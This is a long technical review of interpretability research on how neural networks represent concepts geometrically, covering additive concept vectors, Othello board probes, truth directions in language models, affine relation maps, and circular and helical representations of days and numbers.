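Goodfire also cites studies of image models in which colours lie on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Colour and shape can still combine additively if changing an object's shape moves the whole surface without distorting it. Even then, hue and saturation may interact. On an ordinary colour disc, hue is an angle and saturation is the distance from the centre, so the step from red to green is longer for vivid colours than for pale ones. Whether colour counts as additive depends partly on whether researchers treat it as one concept or several.

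The cited work also finds that activation space reflects the spatial layout of objects, and the same ambiguity applies here. Suppose a network maps horizontal position x and vertical position y to the point (x, y, x² + y²). This surface is curved but additive, since it equals (x, 0, x²) + (0, y, y²). The surface (x, y, xy) is not additive in x and y, because the shift for a change in x depends on y. It becomes additive if the concepts are instead the positions along the two diagonals. A smooth map of space in the activations therefore rules out a single direction for location, but does not determine whether horizontal and vertical position combine additively.

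Uselis and colleagues mention a related proposal by Fel and colleagues (2025), who describe the token activations of the image model DINOv2 as a Minkowski sum. The Minkowski sum of several sets consists of all the points obtained by adding one point from each set. If colours occupy a triangle and shapes a line segment at an angle to it, their Minkowski sum is a triangular prism. A transformer could produce a similar structure because each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights, and the layer adds the contributions of all its heads.

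In a Minkowski sum, a concept can occupy an area or a solid, so the proposal conflicts with the view that each concept needs only one direction. The proposal is consistent with additive structure if colour alone determines the point chosen from the colour set and shape alone determines the point chosen from the shape set. If the colour point also depends on shape, the activations can still lie inside the same prism while their means violate the affine relation.

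### Which attribute belongs to which object

A sum of concept vectors loses information when a picture contains several objects. For a red circle beside a blue square it gives

u(red) + u(circle) + u(blue) + u(square),

and for a blue circle beside a red square it gives exactly the same vector. A network that represented pictures only in this way could recognise both colours and both shapes but not which colour belonged to which shape. Researchers call this the binding problem.

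Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that one list of concept values cannot describe how attributes attach to objects or how objects relate in space. Their example is a cat on a person and a person on a cat, which contain the same two objects. They also cite studies in which vision-language models often fail on unusual combinations of familiar concepts. A failure to bind attributes to objects is consistent with additivity, since the sum above would produce it. To bind them correctly, a model would need something like an interaction term between colour and shape. It could also have separate concepts for "colour of the left object" and "colour of the right object", which would keep the information additive. The three complete grids each vary the properties of a single object, so their R² values do not show which solution a model uses, if any.

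### Vectors from the boundary between classes

A difference-of-means vector is computed from all the activations in two classes. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) proposed a vector that summarises the boundary between the classes instead. The method finds pairs of activations, one from each class, that mark the boundary. It subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales each difference to length 1, and searches for a vector with high average cosine similarity to all of them. The best unit vector points along the average of the scaled differences, so the method still amounts to averaging, but only over pairs near the boundary.

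Walker tested the method on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, using a hidden layer with 64 dimensions. Walker compared the method's boundary vectors with concept activation vectors, which are the weights of a linear classifier for two classes. For almost every pair of digits, a small step along the boundary vector raised the network's score for the target digit more than a step along the classifier's weights, and it generally lowered the score for the other digit more. One reason may be that many different weights separate the same two clouds of activations, so classification loss constrains the direction only loosely.

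Another test asked whether the vector from digit 2 to digit 1, added to the vector from digit 3 to digit 2, resembled the vector from digit 3 to digit 1 more than those from other digits to 1. Boundary vectors succeeded much more often than classifier weights. However, differences of means satisfy this relation automatically, because

(m₁ − m₂) + (m₂ − m₃) = m₁ − m₃.

The test therefore shows that boundary vectors are more consistent with one another than classifier weights are, but it does not show that they improve on means. It also does not test additive structure, because the ten digits are alternative values of one concept and do not form a grid. If the clouds are small compared with the distance between them, all the boundary pairs have nearly the same difference as the class means, so the boundary vector is close to the difference of means. If the clouds are broad or irregular, the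 two can differ considerably, and the boundary vector may better indicate a small change that alters the classification.

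## Evidence from language models: shared directions and affine relations

Unlike sets of rendered pictures, ordinary text does not contain every combination of a few concepts, so studies of language models usually take one property, find a direction for it in some texts and test that direction in others. The result can depend on how researchers define the property, as it did for a model trained on the moves of a board game.

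### Which colour, or whose disc

In Othello, two players place black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and co-workers trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without ever showing it a board. Non-linear probes then recovered the board from its activations better than linear probes did. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the linear test with different labels. Their probes distinguished the discs of the player to move ("mine") from those of the opponent ("yours"):

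| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always choosing the most common state of a square at that point in the game gives an accuracy of 61.8%. Over a full game, a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be about 73% accurate. The plateau at 75% therefore suggests that the linear probe for black and white learnt little beyond which squares were occupied.

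"Mine" means black on odd-numbered turns and white on even ones, so a single direction for "mine" gives colour a parallelism score of −1 between odd and even turns. A non-linear probe can combine the direction with information about whose turn it is.

To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the vector for "mine" to the residual stream at each layer, which should turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. They then counted the network's errors on the altered board, both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and co-workers' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusts activations using a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. Adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc with an average of 0.02 errors.

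The board directions explain only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves in a layer before the one where the probes first recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves once few squares are empty.

The first probes labelled pieces as black or white, which seemed natural to their designers but made a linear representation look non-linear. Nanda and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron holding the squared distance between two objects. This network represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly. However, researchers who can redefine a feature after every failed test will often find a version that a linear probe can read, so a new definition needs evidence other than the probe's success.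 In Othello, that evidence comes from the interventions and from attention heads that attend only to one player's moves.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports training seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learnt very similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in what the paper calls unsupervised grounding. This strengthens the case that such models represent the board, but whether they do so linearly is a separate question.

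### A direction for truth

Researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements in ordinary language from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used templates to write simple statements that place a city in a country ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translate a Spanish word or compare two numbers. Other sets negated these statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

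The "likely" dataset tests whether a probe might mistake plausible text for true text. It contains no factual statements, and its texts end in either the most probable or the hundredth most probable token. Negated statements provide a further check. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability the 70B model assigns to the text is 0.85, but for their negations it is −0.63. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

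The direction from false to true statements was often similar across topics, but not always. In the 13B model at layer 12, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly at right angles. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements had opposite directions in the 13B model but shared a direction in the 70B model.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are at work. One is truth itself, and the other is something like close association, which links "Paris" with "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Let t be the part of the shift from false to true that stays the same under negation, and a the part that reverses. The two shifts and their dot product are then

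d(plain) = t + a, d(negated) = t − a, d(plain)·d(negated) = ‖t‖² − ‖a‖².

As with the coloured shapes, the two shifts are at right angles when their parts, t and a, are equally long. When a, the interaction between truth and negation, is longer than t, the angle between the shifts is more than 90 degrees. Adding the shifts cancels a and leaves 2t, so training on statements together with their negations should remove a. In the experiments, such training improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements.

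Transfer also improved with model size. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Probes trained on the "likely" texts did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

Marks and Tegmark intervened on prompts that contain two labelled examples, followed by a statement about a Spanish word and the text "This statement is:". They added each direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled to move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's probe. The table gives the effect on the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE". A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true statements,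 or labels true statements as false with the same confidence as it does false ones.

| Training texts | Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Probe weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
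| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Likely" | Probe weights | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means had far larger effects than the weights of a logistic probe, although both classified about equally well. This fits the earlier analysis of noisy classes, where the best weights for reading a concept differ in direction from the displacement between its values.

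The direction in the last row comes from texts without any facts, which weakens the claim that the intervention acts on truth alone. For the Spanish statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a vector that makes text look plausible can also change the answer. Interventions on negated statements, where the correlation is strongly negative, would better separate the two explanations.

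### Negation, difficulty and instructions

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that how well a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The probes were trained on plain statements about six topics and tested on their negations, in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the earlier paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes to a statement, but weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks.

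Poulis and colleagues show that how well a probe generalizes to negated statements also depends on the layer. They measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

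The reversal follows from the relative size of the two parts. At layer 7, the part that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the constant part explained about 10%. If the two parts are perpendicular, the shifts for plain and negated statements have a cosine of about −0.58. At layer 12, each part explained about 33%, which makes the shifts perpendicular, and in later layers the constant part dominated. Bürger and co-workers studied layer 12 and proposed in 2024 that truth occupies a plane spanned by two such directions. Poulis and colleagues argue that this plane is a feature of a transitional stage of the computation, not a general property of truth.

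Transfer also fails when a statement takes several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, while a probe trained on two-city versions scored 0.57. Truth was therefore partly readable from these activations, but along a different direction. For sums with three operations, even probes trained on such sums often did poorly, and when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, the AUROC was only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, so the models may not have known which of the harder statements were true. The harder statements are also longer, which could affect the probes.

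The same study compared bare statements with statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the weights of probes trained in the two settings were almost orthogonal. Because probe weights also depend on noise, testing each probe in the other setting is more informative. In this test, probes for sums lost some accuracy, while those for simple facts failed sharply at certain layers. In other cases, the question improved transfer between topics. For a probe trained on sums with one operation, adding the question raised the average AUROC on simple statements about cities from 0.96 to 1.0.

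### Directions that reverse during a conversation

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single statements transfer well to short conversations in which the model tells a lie at the end. They transfer less well when the lie comes earlier. Ending every prompt with the same phrase, which asks the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation, considerably improved transfer.

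A conversation can also reverse a probe's output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed "Yes" or "No" after a factual question. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. Afterwards, false answers to new questions lay further along the "factual" direction than true ones. An "ethics" direction reversed in the same way.

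One explanation is that the probe had learnt to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labelled by factual truth. They tested the new probe during two scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it swapped true and false for answers about the conversation's topic.

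The model's answers changed along with its activations. Its accuracy on general questions was 99% without a conversation and 95% after either one. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, and from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras. In a scripted argument between two models about their own consciousness, the direction switched back and forth as the model changed sides. Stories on similar themes, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the role the model is playing and need not reflect any lasting change in its knowledge.

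The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change, so larger models may adapt more to a conversation. But the study covers few conversations, and it measured activations after an answer was already in the prompt, so it is hard to tell whether the direction had any part in producing the answer. In separate experiments, adding the same vector before the answer sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

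A model may still hold information about the truth when a probe's answers are reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where a model complies with its instructions. If the prescribed answer determines the true one in all of these cases, neither training nor testing on them can show which of the two a probe has learnt. Training on a mixture of contexts in which the prescribed answer does not determine the true one recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer. The mixed training also used labelled examples from the new contexts and more data overall, which may explain part of the gain.

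The formula for negation also applies here, with t now the part of the shift that stays the same in every context and a the part that follows the prescribed answer. A probe trained in one context can learn t + a and fail wherever a reverses, even though t alone would work everywhere. But training on a mixture of contexts removes only the unwanted parts that vary within the mixture. The opposite-day prompts helped separate truth from one instruction, but the resulting probe still failed in conversations where the model played a role. That probe was trained only on general questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether another direction would separate true from false statements about consciousness or chakras in every conversation.

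### Relations as affine maps

Many facts relate one item to another, such as France to its capital, Paris. Word-vector offsets describe such a relation as o = s + v, where s is the subject's vector, o is the object's vector, and v is the same for every pair in the relation. An affine map, o = Ws + b, is more flexible and includes the offset as the case where W is the identity matrix.

Hernandez and co-workers described in 2024 how to obtain such a map from a model's own computation. In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", let s be the middle-layer activation for "France", and let F(s) be the activation from which the model predicts the next token. For a subject with activation s near a known subject s₀, calculus gives the approximation

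F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s₀)(s − s₀),

where J(s₀) is the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. The right-hand side is an affine map of s. To obtain one map for the relation, they averaged over a few example subjects s_i:

W = average of J(s_i), b = average of F(s_i) − J(s_i)s_i.

This method works only if the derivative of F is similar for all subjects of a relation, as a one-dimensional case shows. If F(s) = 2s + 1, every example has slope 2 and intercept 1, so the average map is exact. If F(s) = s² and the examples are s = 1 and s = 3, the slopes are 2 and 6 and the intercepts are −1 and −9. The average map is then 4s − 5, which gives −1 and 7 instead of the true values, 1 and 9.

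Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map Ws + b leads to the same most likely next token as the full computation. It compares the map with the model's answers rather than the facts, so a map can score well by reproducing the model's mistakes. As in the analogy tests, only the top-ranked token has to match, so high faithfulness does not show that Ws + b equals F(s).

The co-occurrence result of Merullo and co-workers (2025) may explain why an affine map works for countries and capitals but not for companies and chief executives. If a country and its capital often appear together in the training text, the middle-layer activation for the country may already contain the capital's name, and the later layers only have to output it. For a company, the later layers may still have to look up the name, through a computation whose derivative differs for each company.

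In their survey, Lee and colleagues classify Merullo and co-workers' study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B as the only empirical analysis of when linear representations occur. They list the rarer relations under "representation not found", which is appropriately cautious because a failed affine map does not show what form the relation takes instead. Relations with frequent pairs may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how uniformly texts express them.

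A small experiment supports a causal role for co-occurrence in the linear encoding of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so knowing whether earlier statements were true helped to predict later ones. The network first memorised individual facts and, much later in training, learnt to separate true from false linearly, which reduced its prediction loss. Experiments with pretrained language models were consistent with this pattern, but the full process has been reproduced only in the toy model.

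### Facts stated in the prompt

A model can also answer questions about facts it first encounters in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains these facts: "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Changing the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats shifts the activation at the end of the prompt. Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that this shift depends mainly on the order in which the prompt states the facts, rather than on the two names.

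Zhou averages the shift over many prompts and calls the result an ordinal vector. The hypothesis behind it is a form of additive structure,

activation = (vector for the prompt) + (vector for the position of the fact in question) + small error,

in which the position vectors are the same for all prompts. Tests on three models, at one late-middle layer in each, gave the following results:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
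|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the ordinal vector and the shift for new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between ordinal vectors when the two facts swap places | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Variation between questions that position explains | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Answers that the ordinal vector moves to the intended fact | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |

For the last row, Zhou used new prompts with four facts each and added an ordinal vector to the activation at the end of the prompt. For example, adding the vector from the first position to the second should make the model answer a question about the first fact with the content of the second. Random vectors of the same length caused such a switch in at most 0.01% of cases.

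A name's position in the order of names usually matches its fact's position in the order of facts, so Zhou also tested passages in which one fact has two subjects, such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position.

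The vector also worked for other relations. Zhou computed it from sentences about eating, then changed only its length to apply it to sentences about owning animals, visiting cities and three other topics. The rescaled vector performed within five percentage points of one computed specifically for each relation.

This is a problem for vectors meant to represent a relation or a person in a prompt. If every example states the facts in the same order, the average difference between two questions can encode position and fail when the order changes. In one test, prompts described what two people eat and carry. When Zhou rearranged the facts but kept the vector for the original pair of questions, the vector switched Qwen's answer to the other person's fact in 9.0% of cases. Choosing the vector by the new positions raised this to 69.7%. Researchers can guard against this by varying the order of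 the facts in the examples used to compute a vector.

The same prompts form a grid of two people and two relations, so they can test the parallelogram directly. If person and relation combined additively, the joint shift, which changes both, would equal the sum of the two separate shifts. In Qwen, the joint shift produced the intended answer in 68.5% of cases, but the sum did so in only 43.8%. In the three models, the interaction term (the difference between the joint shift and the sum) was 51% to 59% as long as the joint shift.

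Position vectors can produce such an interaction by themselves. Suppose they are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the facts come in the order Alice eats, Alice carries, Bob eats, Bob carries. The affine combination is then 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. If the last two facts swap places, it becomes 2 − 4 − 1 + 0 = −3, even though the people and relations are the same. Zhou predicted the interaction in new prompts from the position vectors alone. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.38 to 0.47 with the measured interaction, compared with −0.02 when the positions were shuffled. Position explains part of why the parallelogram fails, but much of the interaction comes from something else.

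The finding is compatible with the affine maps for capitals, because those maps concern facts a model learnt in training. The finding comes mostly from short lists with fixed sentence patterns. In short paragraphs with more varied wording, the ordinal vector still moved 44.5% of answers in Qwen and 42.4% in Gemma, but only 14.0% in Llama. Even in lists, the vector works only in certain layers. In one set of prompts, it moved 44.3% of Gemma's answers at block 22 and none at block 23, where the activations begin to carry the content of the answer.

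## Simplices, circles and curves

Truth and the owner of an Othello disc take only a few values, so a single shift can turn one value into another. Other concepts have many values, such as kinds of animal, or values that repeat in a cycle, such as days of the week. Networks can arrange these values in regular patterns that a single direction cannot represent.

### Categories as corners

The theory of concept directions began with pairs such as "king" and "queen". Categories lack such pairs, because no word matches "dog" in everything except being an animal. Park and colleagues therefore define a category by its set of words. Adding the vector a for "animal" to a context vector should not change the odds of "dog" against "eagle". The log-odds formula gives the change as a·[g(dog) − g(eagle)], where g is a token vector. This must be zero for every pair of animals, so all animal words have the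 same dot product with a. All other words also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Choosing the length of a then gives

a·g(y) = ‖a‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise.

Because the vectors now have definite lengths, they can be added and subtracted. Park and colleagues tested on WordNet whether a is perpendicular to both b − m and m − a, where a, m and b are the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird".

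They derive these right angles from their requirements on interventions, but a short calculation in the whitened space gives the same result. There, with a suitable origin, the dot product of two vectors u and v is the average of [u·g(y)][v·g(y)] over all words y. Let p be the share of words that name mammals. Applied to m and itself, the rule gives ‖m‖² = p‖m‖⁴, so p‖m‖² = 1. Only mammal words contribute to the average for a and m, so

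a·m = p‖a‖²‖m‖² = ‖a‖², and therefore a·(m − a) = 0.

The same argument gives a·b = ‖a‖², so a·(b − m) = 0 too. Successive steps are also perpendicular, which makes the vector for "dog" a sum of perpendicular steps from organism to animal, mammal and dog. (Park and colleagues whiten around the mean word vector, which makes little difference for categories that contain a small share of the vocabulary.)

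The calculation uses only the fact that every mammal is an animal. This is consistent with the result that nested categories also produced right angles in the shuffled vocabulary.

Park and colleagues expected categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, to have similar vectors, because both contain the animal vector. In Gemma-2B, categories that were closer in WordNet had more similar vectors, and shuffling the vocabulary removed the similarity between siblings. Neither chance nor nesting explains this result. However, it also shows that the estimated vectors differ from the ideal ones. The ideal vectors for mammals and birds would be nearly orthogonal in the whitened space, because no word names both a mammal and a bird.

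The interventions were also accurate only on average. Adding a unit vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1. The theory requires that this leave the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words unchanged for every word pair. The average change was −0.06, but the standard deviation across pairs was 1.2, and a change of 1.2 multiplies or divides the odds by more than three.

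Park and colleagues represent a concept with several categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as the polytope whose corners are the category vectors. They prove that k categories form a simplex, with k − 1 dimensions, if contexts can give those categories any combination of probabilities. But finding a simplex is weak evidence for the theory, because k random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form one too. The theory also predicts that words sit at the corners, though Park acknowledges that they are slightly dispersed in practice.

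If "kind of animal" counts as one concept, a simplex contradicts the claim that each concept has a single direction. Each contrast between two categories still has its own direction, so the subspace and intervention versions of the linear hypothesis can hold for every pair.

The theory covers only the last layer and categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players.

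### Categories as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes concepts by their attributes instead of their members. In its example, a bird can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, while an eagle has these attributes and can also hunt. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which form a linear probe. A concept occupies the region where the probes for all its attributes are positive. The region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird" because the probe for hunting must also be positive there.

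A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a meet and a join. For concepts, the meet is the broadest concept that falls under both, and the join is the narrowest concept that covers both. The paper proves that thresholded directions always produce such a lattice. The proof assumes almost nothing about the language model, because any table of objects and attributes has a concept lattice. Random vectors and thresholds would produce one too, so the evidence depends on whether the model's lattice matches real categories.

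The paper tests this on WordNet, using attribute labels from GPT-4o. The table shows results for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 100.

| Method | F1 for attributes of animals | F1 for "is a kind of" relations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 82.5 | 77.1 |
| Baseline using averages | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| Random baseline | 45.3 | 47.3 |

The example joins are plausible. For "dog" and "wolf", the highest-ranked words include "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meets are less convincing. For "horse" and "zebra", the method returns "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a kind of zebra.

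The lattice account depends on the measurement version of the linear hypothesis, since it combines several probes. It places few constraints on averages, because a region defined by probes does not determine where the mean of its members lies.

### Days on a circle

No single nonzero shift can represent a relation that returns to its starting point, such as "the next day". If "the next day" worked like the step from "king" to "queen", the same vector v would lead from Monday to Tuesday, from Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on. Seven steps lead back to Monday, so Monday + 7v = Monday, and v must be zero.

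A circle avoids this problem. With a radius of 1, the seven days have these positions:

| Day | Position | Step to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0.00, −0.87) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
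| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

Each step has length 0.87 and turns 51.4° from the previous one, so the cosine between the steps from Monday and from Thursday is −0.90. The seven steps add up to zero, so a difference-of-means vector for "the next day" would be zero. Leaving out the step from Sunday to Monday would be worse, because the mean of the other six has length 0.14 and points from Monday towards Sunday, the previous day.

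A single rotation by 51.4° takes every day to the next. This is an affine map of the form Wx + b, like those that work for countries and capitals, even though no constant offset works. The circle also produces affine relations. For any three consecutive days,

p(yesterday) + p(tomorrow) − 1.247 p(today) − 0.753 p̄ = 0,

where p̄ is the mean over the week. The coefficients sum to zero, but the relation is not a parallelogram.

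A circle contradicts the strong version of the linear hypothesis, and for the relation "next day" it also contradicts the subspace version. Linear probes can still separate any single day, or any run of consecutive days, from the rest. Additive structure across concepts can also hold if the same circle appears in every context, for example in both English and French.

Two coordinates can represent two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that never occur together. The seven points on the circle are irreducible. However the axes are turned,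 one coordinate limits the possible values of the other, so the two are not independent. No line passes through more than two of the points, so each coordinate is nonzero for most of them.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder uses only a few vectors at a time, so it needs many similar vectors to reproduce a whole circle. They therefore grouped the learnt vectors by cosine similarity and examined the activations that each group reconstructed on its own. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The weekday group was less reducible than typical groups, according to approximate measures of independence and of how many activations lie close to one line.

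Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also seem to use the circles to calculate with days and months, such as when finding which day falls a given number of days after another. Engels and colleagues support this with interventions that insert a fitted version of an activation into the network. They also report that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time.

### Numbers on a helix

Counting combines a line with several cycles, since numbers keep growing while their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For whole numbers from 0 to 99, they model the activation of a number a as

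helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where the matrix C places these nine numbers in the latent space. The first entry is a straight line, and the other pairs have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Adding 1 to a number moves the linear coordinate by a fixed amount but turns the cycles by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6°. Adding 10 leaves the three shorter cycles unchanged and turns only the longest one, by 36°. The shift from adding 10 is therefore closer to constant than the shift from adding 1. For whole numbers, the period-2 cycle reduces to a single direction that separates even from odd, so one representation can contain both straight and circular parts.

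To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran them on a sum a′ + b and replaced the activation of a′ with a fitted activation for a. They measured how much this increased the score (logit) for the answer a + b. The table gives this increase for several replacements in GPT-J, at the best layer, as a percentage of the increase from inserting the full activation for a. "Nine main directions" keeps only the projection of the real activation onto the first nine principal components.

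| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix worked nearly as well as the full activation, and the circles without the line worked almost as well as the helix. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms did much worse. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Removing the helix dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But on division, multiplication and the equation, the nine main directions did better than the helix, so these tasks probably use additional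 structure.

The models cannot add two numbers simply by adding their vectors, because the cycles need a different operation. For any angles x and y,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The fully connected parts of layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix(a + b) reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components did.

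The helix fits the measurement version, because a linear probe can read a number's size or parity. It contradicts the intervention version for the operation "add one", because no fixed vector adds one to every number. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral arrangement of the chemical elements in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters the current line contains. Its activations for successive counts form another curve, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used to analyse the task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests whether the shape of such a curve is useful for training. Models trained towards an ideal helix misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 for models trained towards evenly spaced points on a straight line and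 7.9 for models trained to report the count. Training directly on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

The helix describes only part of this curve, explaining 18% of the variation in the original model over counts from 20 to 300. Removing its three dimensions had little effect at line widths in the main range, but increased the error as lines became wider.

### Where curves come from

A curve can preserve the distances between values even though straight lines through the latent space take shortcuts. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea by relating cosine similarity to distance along the curve. Suppose the activations have length 1 and the cosine between two of them depends only on the distance δ between their values, as f(δ). Their squared distance in the latent space is then

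‖z₁ − z₂‖² = 2 − 2f(δ) ≈ −f″(0) δ² for small δ.

The length of a small step is therefore proportional to δ, and so is the length of the curve between two values. On the circle of days, the straight-line distance from Monday to Thursday is only 2.25 times that from Monday to Tuesday, but the distance along the circle is exactly three times as great.

This relation does not explain why similarity should depend only on distance. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this regularity to word co-occurrence in text. How often two months occur together depends on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry in word-embedding models, whose dot products approximate co-occurrence statistics.

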